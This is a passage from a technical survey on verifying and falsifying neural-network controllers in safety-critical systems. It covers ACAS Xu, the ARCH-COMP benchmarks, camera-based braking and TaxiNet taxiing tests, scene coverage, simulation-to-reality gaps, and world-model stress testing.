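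If states above 2 are unsafe, this enclosure overlaps the unsafe set after two steps, so the result is inconclusive even though the system is safe. Better tools track how $x$ and $u$ are related, or divide the starting set into smaller pieces, but both methods take more computation. A collision avoidance system is also harder to analyse because a set has to branch when the network chooses different advisories for different states in it, and the branches multiply every second.

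Researchers had used a set-based method to prove that Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, is safe when both aircraft fly at fixed speeds. That proof took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds in 61 seconds on 128 processors, which is at most about two processor-hours. However, their proof applies to the rounded system and does not allow for sensor errors or pilot delay.

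### The 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP competition has a separate category for verifying systems with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, some with several versions. The table shows the number of results that each tool reported.

| Tool | Proved safe or correct | Found a violation | Undecided |
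|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

These tools need something other than large enclosures to find violations. CORA, for example, first simulates random runs. If a run breaks the requirement, CORA calculates a reachable set around that single run to rule out numerical error as the cause.

The tools can also give conflicting results because they analyse different models. On a pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, while immrax found a violation. The benchmark's controller acts at fixed intervals and holds its output in between, but immrax models it as acting continuously.

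One benchmark, VerticalCAS, comes from the same family as ACAS Xu but advises the ownship to climb or descend. It has nine small networks, one for each previous advisory. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot responds moderately | Pilot makes the worst allowed response |
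|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | violation |
| 25.5 | violation | violation |
| 28.5 | violation | violation |

CORA and CROWN-Reach obtained all eight results in less than half a second each. These violations are not near mid-air collisions, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the ten seconds end.

The violations at the two fastest descents are not evidence of a fault in the networks either. The strongest acceleration in the model is one third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at 25.5 feet per second and immediately accelerates upwards at this rate, it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds, so no advisory could have met the requirement from that starting state. At 22.5 feet per second, the same response would keep the aircraft at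 least 105 feet apart, so the outcome depends on the advisory and on how the pilot responds.

Two benchmarks remain difficult. In the first, a spacecraft docks with another and must keep its speed below a limit that depends on distance. Simulations by CORA's team look stable, but CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grows until it is useless. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of each starting velocity, and no tool has solved the full problem. In the second benchmark, a cart balances a pole and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run calls the network 500 times. CORA proved this controller correct only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width along each of four axes, leaving less than 3% of its volume.

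*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier and included a fifth tool, NNV, which did not take part the next year. The other four tools proved and disproved almost exactly the same properties in both years. The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on one pendulum benchmark falling from 40 minutes to 14.

The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. ACAS Xu's 45 networks have 13,500 neurons in total, and the full system is not among the benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues suggest including larger networks and more complex plants in future competitions.

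## Camera-guided braking and taxiing: searching through a perception network

Bak and Tran could run each ACAS Xu network on every input it might receive, because rounding left only finitely many. This is impossible for a network that takes camera images as input. Two numbers, the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, can describe the physical state of an emergency braking system. But a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits.

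Almost all of those images are coloured noise that no camera would record on a road. Engineers therefore search over scene features, such as the time of day or the position of a parked car, and use a renderer to turn each scene into an image. This leaves only a few dimensions to search, and each counterexample is a scene that an engineer can describe and recreate.

The camera also adds a part to the loop that has no formula. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) models the loop as

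$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ C(I(s_t))\big),$$

where $I(s)$ is the image that the camera takes in state $s$, $C$ turns the image into an action, and $f$ moves the plant. An engineer can run $f$ and $C$ on a computer, but $I$ depends on the light, the weather and the road surface, so only a camera or a renderer can supply it.

Most misread images cause no hazard. If a network misses a stopped car 200 m ahead in one frame, it can still detect the car in any of many later frames. An engineer who tests the network alone will find many such errors without knowing which could lead to a crash.

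### Finding the states that depend on the camera

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use the closed loop to decide which images are worth searching. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the loop with an imaginary perception network that is always right, and find the starting states from which the car avoids a collision.
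2. Do the same with a network that is always wrong.
3. Take the states that are safe in step 1 but unsafe in step 2. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for images from this region that the real network misreads. This step runs only the network.
5. Simulate the complete system with those images, and keep the cases that break the requirement.

For example, suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s², its radar detects obstacles within 30 m, and its camera can detect them from farther away. With radar alone, the car can stop from speeds up to 17.3 m/s. If the camera detects an obstacle at 50 m, the car can stop from speeds up to 22.4 m/s. If the car starts 50 m from the obstacle, errors by the camera's neural network can therefore cause a crash only between these two speeds, since a faster car would crash even if the network made no errors.

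Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to a Simulink model of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The car starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 m away, and the distance must stay above zero. Radar measures distances up to 30 m, and beyond that the system relies on an image classifier to detect the vehicle. The braking system's four modes are safe, warning, braking and collision mitigation. The method's first two steps involve no images, so the falsification tool Breach could map the safe starting states over just speed and distance.

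The two imaginary networks do not cover every possibility, because a real network is right in some frames and wrong in others. If a controller can respond to an obstacle in two ways, alternating between them may be worse than keeping to either. A state could therefore be safe with both imaginary networks but unsafe with a real one, and the search would miss it because it lies outside the region of uncertainty. Dreossi and colleagues also describe a shorter version that skips step 2 and searches every state that is safe with the always-right network. This version includes the missed states but has more images to search.

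### Searching for misread images

For step 4, the researchers generated pictures of a car on a desert road and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

They placed 1,000 test points in this three-dimensional space with a lattice sequence, which spaces points evenly by a fixed rule. In two dimensions, the $i$-th of $m$ points is $(i/m,\ \{i\alpha\})$, where $\alpha$ is an irrational number and $\{i\alpha\}$ is the part of $i\alpha$ after the decimal point. With $m=5$ and $\alpha=\sqrt2$, the second coordinates are 0.414, 0.828, 0.243, 0.657 and 0.071, so each fifth of that axis contains exactly one point.

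They then interpolated between the results to map where each classifier probably fails. On 300 further random pictures, the map wrongly predicted AlexNet's result 8.7% of the time and Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time, although Inception-v3 recognised more of the cars. AlexNet mostly missed cars in the middle of the road. The researchers suggest that such cars may have been too rare in its training data.

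### Confirming the failures in closed loop

The table shows how AlexNet's errors affected the complete system. The last column gives the robustness, which for this requirement is the smallest distance reached. Negative values mean the simulated car drove through the obstacle.

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Position of the other car | Smallest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | middle of the road | −24.60 |
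| 27 | 45 | middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | far right | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | far left | 12.41 |

Moving the other car sideways was enough to change a collision into a stop with 9 or 12 m to spare. As with the transmission's gear requirements, the score barely guides a search until the classifier's output changes, which is a good reason to spread the test images evenly.

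Other misread images did no harm. Starting at 28 mph from 50 m away, 24 mph from 35 m, or 25 mph from 45 m, the car still stopped at least 7 m short. Inception-v3 made an isolated error on a car 4.88 m away, but at that distance the braking system uses radar and ignores the classifier.

Each of these counterexamples specifies a single picture, whereas a real camera sends a new one every fraction of a second. A second experiment came closer to this with a driving simulator that rendered a sequence of images. An eight-layer network with 95% accuracy on its validation images had to detect cows on the road. The researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the strength of the red colour channel, and found a cluster of misread images. Most of the simulations with these images ended in a collision. The researchers did not compute a region of uncertainty for this system, so the experiment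 does not show how much work that step saves.

### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

The second case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A hand-written control law then uses these estimates to set the steering.

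Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the control law for a later benchmark based on the same task. With $\hat p$ for the estimated distance and $\hat\theta$ for the estimated angle, the steering angle is

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

If the angle estimate is correct, the aircraft settles on a straight path only where $\hat p = 0$. A network that always estimates the aircraft's position as 2 m too far left therefore makes it settle 2 m to the right of the centreline. The control law can correct the effect of a wrong estimate from a single frame, but a steady error keeps the aircraft off the centreline.

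In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. They used VerifAI, a toolkit for falsifying and debugging systems with learned components, introduced in *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019). The engineer describes the possible scenes in Scenic, a language for writing probability distributions over scenes. VerifAI then chooses scenes, runs the simulator, computes the robustness and records every run in a table.

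The search had six parameters:

- the starting position across the runway, up to 8 m either side of the centreline
- the starting position along the runway, up to 2,000 m from its beginning
- the starting heading, up to 30° off
- the type of cloud, with six options
- the amount of rain
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Since many runs started farther away than that, the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run:

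$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}\,(\text{distance from centreline} \le 1.5).$$

They chose the starting ranges so that this was always possible. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. Failures were therefore easy to find, and most of the work went into explaining them.

### Diagnosing the failures

The researchers plotted robustness against each parameter and found three main patterns. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. Finally, it performed poorly at 2 to 3 pm under a clear sky, which was harder to explain because the runway was bright and easy to see.

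Comparing images from different times suggested that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon fluctuations. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the sky clear, varied only the time of day and ran the simulations with and without shadows. Without shadows, the fluctuations disappeared.

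Next, to locate the fault, they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and reran the counterexamples. Every run then met the requirement, so the control law was sound and the network's errors had caused all the failures. The braking case also used an always-right network, but before the search, to narrow it.

### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues trained new versions on images drawn from their Scenic description, with the same number of images as the original.

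| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spaced scenes (Halton sequence) | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes near the intersection and the start | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on broader data made the network's performance independent of time of day and cloud, but failures at the intersection remained. For the last version, half of the training images came from the stretch around the intersection, up from a fifth. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. This version performed worse than the other retrained versions over the rest of the runway.

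Training further on known failures did not help either. The researchers took the network trained on random scenes and trained it on 20% more images. More random scenes raised its success rate from 82% to 85%. Scenes from an automatic search for failures left it at 82%, and scenes from the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. Adding counterexamples to the training data may therefore not improve the system, and an engineer should repeat the whole search after retraining.

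That automatic search used cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly moves the distribution of test scenes towards those that fail. After about 1,200 runs, 95% of its scenes started between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway, and nearly all the rest started in the first 200 m. The search had found the worst places, but an engineer could have learned little about failures elsewhere from its output alone.

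As with the condenser, these percentages are not failure rates in service, because aircraft seldom start taxiing 8 m off the centreline at an angle of 30°. Fremont and colleagues still consider the remaining 14% far too high for a safety-critical system. They note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

### Covering combinations of scene features

TaxiNet's shadow problem appeared only when a clear sky and an afternoon hour coincided, so an engineer who changed one feature at a time from a cloudy morning could have missed it. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten features with two values each give 1,024 scenes. As a compromise, k-wise coverage requires that for any $k$ features, every combination of their values appears in at least one test.

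Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, built this measure into a framework for generating driving scenes. One of their examples has three features with two values each: two or four lanes, no other cars or five, and noon or evening light. There are eight scenes in all, but four are enough for $k=2$:

| Test | Lanes | Other cars | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | noon |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | evening |
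| 3 | 4 | 0 | evening |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | noon |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. Ten such features form 45 pairs with 180 combinations, and six well-chosen tests can cover them all. Paracosm chooses discrete values at random, which is simpler but takes more tests. After 31 random tests, the chance of missing a particular combination is $(3/4)^{31}$, or 0.013%, so the chance of missing at least one of the 180 is at most 2.4%.

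The researchers used these scenes to test a network that labels which pixels of an image show road. They had trained it on scenes with two lanes, five cars and noon light. The share of other pixels that it wrongly labelled as road shows why combinations matter:

| | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 5–6% | 19–22% |
| Four lanes | 20–21% | 7% |

Averaged over the other features, the error is 13% at noon and 14% in the evening, and 13% with two lanes and 14% with four. Neither feature seems to matter on its own, but some combinations have three or four times the error of others. The four tests above include all four cells of this table, but they would miss a problem that appeared only with four lanes, five cars and evening light. Catching that problem requires $k=3$.

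### Gaps between continuous values

For continuous features, such as fog density, Majumdar and colleagues use dispersion, which they define as the volume of the largest box that contains no test, instead of the radius of the largest empty ball. They tested a network that drives directly from camera images in a scene where a pedestrian steps into the road. The two parameters were the pedestrian's speed and the car's distance at that moment.

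With 100 tests each, random sampling left an empty rectangle covering 9.2% of the parameter space, and a Halton sequence left one covering 4.1%. Random sampling found seven collisions and the Halton sequence found ten, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers used the last 15 tests to search near the fastest collisions, the Halton version found 20 collisions in total, though many were variations on ones it had already found. The pedestrian's speed ranged up to 10 m/s, close to a world-class sprinter's, so some of the collisions are unlikely to occur on a road.

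Paracosm's combined measure requires the discrete values to be k-wise covering and the continuous values to have low dispersion, but it calculates the dispersion over all the tests together. A set of tests could therefore score well even if every test with a blue lead car had light fog. Ruling this out requires calculating the dispersion separately for each combination of discrete values, which takes many more tests.

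In another experiment, a car using the same type of network had to follow a lead car through fog. There were 12 collisions in the 51 tests with lighter fog and none in the 49 with denser fog. But in 15 of the 49 denser-fog tests, it moved less than 5 m in 15 seconds. The researchers caught this only because they had also required the car to move; with the collision requirement alone, dense fog would have looked like the safest condition.

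### From rendered scenes to real roads

A simulator can mislead an engineer by missing failures that occur in reality or by producing failures that do not occur in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem false confidence and the second false alarms.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured both on a test track. A car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, turned right while a pedestrian hesitated while crossing. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. The car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of 1,294 simulations. The researchers recreated seven of the simulated cases on the track with a dummy pedestrian and ran each several times.

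| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Marginally safe (3 cases) | 10 | 1 |
| Safe (2 cases) | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was useful for choosing which tests to run. If the runs were independent, a split this clear would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but they may not be, because they repeat only seven cases. Three of the eight runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were false alarms. Only one run of a marginally safe case was unsafe, an example of false confidence in the simulation. The car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

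The simulator was not accurate enough to prove anything about the real car. The researchers compared trajectories using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two trajectories and counts a metre's offset or a second's delay as 1. On four track runs, the distance between the real car's trajectory and simulations of the same run averaged 5 to 11. A simulated margin larger than this could also hold on the track, but the largest margin among the seven cases was 3.45 m.

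Apollo used lidar for perception in these tests, so they provide little evidence about rendered camera images. The collision happened after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, but the researchers attributed four of the other five unsafe runs to its planning, which alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. A comparison of two constant networks can miss this kind of switching.

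In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks. They repeated the tests entirely in simulation, with the real car receiving simulated images, and with virtual objects inserted into real images. Differences between these setups in what the sensors recorded changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how the car moved. Inserting virtual objects into real images reproduced real failures best. It also lets engineers test an obstacle without putting one on the track, although every test still needs a physical car.

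No comparable evidence exists for the taxiing failures. Fremont and colleagues argue that failures like these could easily arise in the real world, but they tested only in X-Plane. The early-morning and intersection failures have plausible physical causes. The shadow failure depends on how realistically X-Plane draws shadows, and *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) quotes engineers who named lighting and shadows among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce. A direct check would be to photograph a runway on a clear afternoon, render the same view, and compare the network's estimates from the two images.

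This kind of comparison is better than asking whether the two images look alike. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* points out that a substitute camera has to match the real one only in the features the controller responds to. If $\hat I$ is the substitute, the goal is $C(\hat I(s)) \approx C(I(s))$, and the pixels may differ. But the match holds for only one controller. After retraining, the network may respond to details that the substitute gets wrong.

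Researchers have largely not measured how a simulation's realism relates to test results. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not establish which differences change a test result from pass to fail.

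### Proofs with a learned camera

The methods in the braking and taxiing studies from 2017 to 2020 could find failures but could not prove that there were none. By 2026, researchers could prove the absence of failures in small camera-guided systems by replacing the camera with a neural network that generates an image for each state. The whole loop then consists of functions that verification tools can analyse.

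Akinwande and colleagues did this for a newer braking benchmark. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32×32-pixel image, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the starting speeds and distances into 10,000 cells and first ran random simulations in each, which found most of the failures. For the remaining cells, they used set-based reachability, splitting sets that were too large to give a conclusive result. They also worked backwards from the unsafe states, as Bak and Tran did.

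| Substitute camera | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The backward calculation proved 3,774 of the greyscale cells safe, more than any other part of the method. The researchers had analysed three of the undecided colour cells, but not yet the rest.

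The complete result applies to the greyscale camera, which is the less realistic of the two. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, its images scored 0.449 against held-out images from a driving simulator, while the colour images scored 0.823. No theorem connects either substitute camera to a real one. For the colour system, the researchers also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a type that is easier to verify, which more than doubled the distance errors.

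Another advantage of the colour camera is that its variable inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a cell proved safe is safe for a stated range of those conditions. The greyscale camera varies its images with random numbers that have no direct physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof covers.

Some of the failures may be unavoidable. The modelled car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so from 15 m/s it needs 14.2 m to stop, and any run that starts closer than that ends in a crash whatever the camera shows. Rerunning the failing cells with a perfect distance estimate, as in the first step of the method by Dreossi and colleagues, would show how many of the failures depend on perception.

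### Searching inside a learned simulator

Other recent work replaces the whole simulator with a video world model, a network that generates future camera images from past images and planned actions. The network starts from random noise, so the same actions can lead to different videos. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches over this noise for videos that show a failure.

The driving model has about a million noise values, far too many to sample, so the method follows a gradient. A second model, which can interpret video, gives probabilities for "yes" and "no" on whether a described event, such as "a collision occurs", appears. The score is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, and it guides the search much as robustness does elsewhere. Another term keeps the noise statistically ordinary, because unusual noise produces impossible videos.

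The search raised the share of high-impact outcomes detected from 54% to 94%. Using the search to avoid risky actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. Engineers no longer have to list the scene features in advance, but the plausibility of each failure is based only on the world model, so they must still check the failure on the real system.

World models can also predict success for actions that fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a world model on 484 action sequences that had failed in a conventional simulator, and the model predicted success for about 80% of them. After further training on altered actions with known outcomes, this fell to between 30% and 43% in four versions of the model. On a physical robot arm, similar training reduced the share of failures that looked like successes from 90% to 33%. In the simulated tests, however,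 one retrained model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31% before the extra training. A search that uses such a model can therefore miss real failures and report false ones, even after the extra training.

Many newer policies go straight from images to actions. They have no separate distance estimate that an engineer could replace with the true value, so the test that located TaxiNet's fault is not available. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that predicts a video of what its actions will do, which offers another way to locate a fault. Its developers reviewed 20 failures in familiar scenes and 20 in altered ones. In the familiar scenes, 19 of the predicted videos correctly showed the failure, so the policy had chosen the wrong action despite an accurate prediction. In the altered scenes, 13 failures came from misreading the scene. A search that varies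 only the scene's appearance is suited to finding misreadings, but an engineer also has to vary the task to find wrong choices of action.
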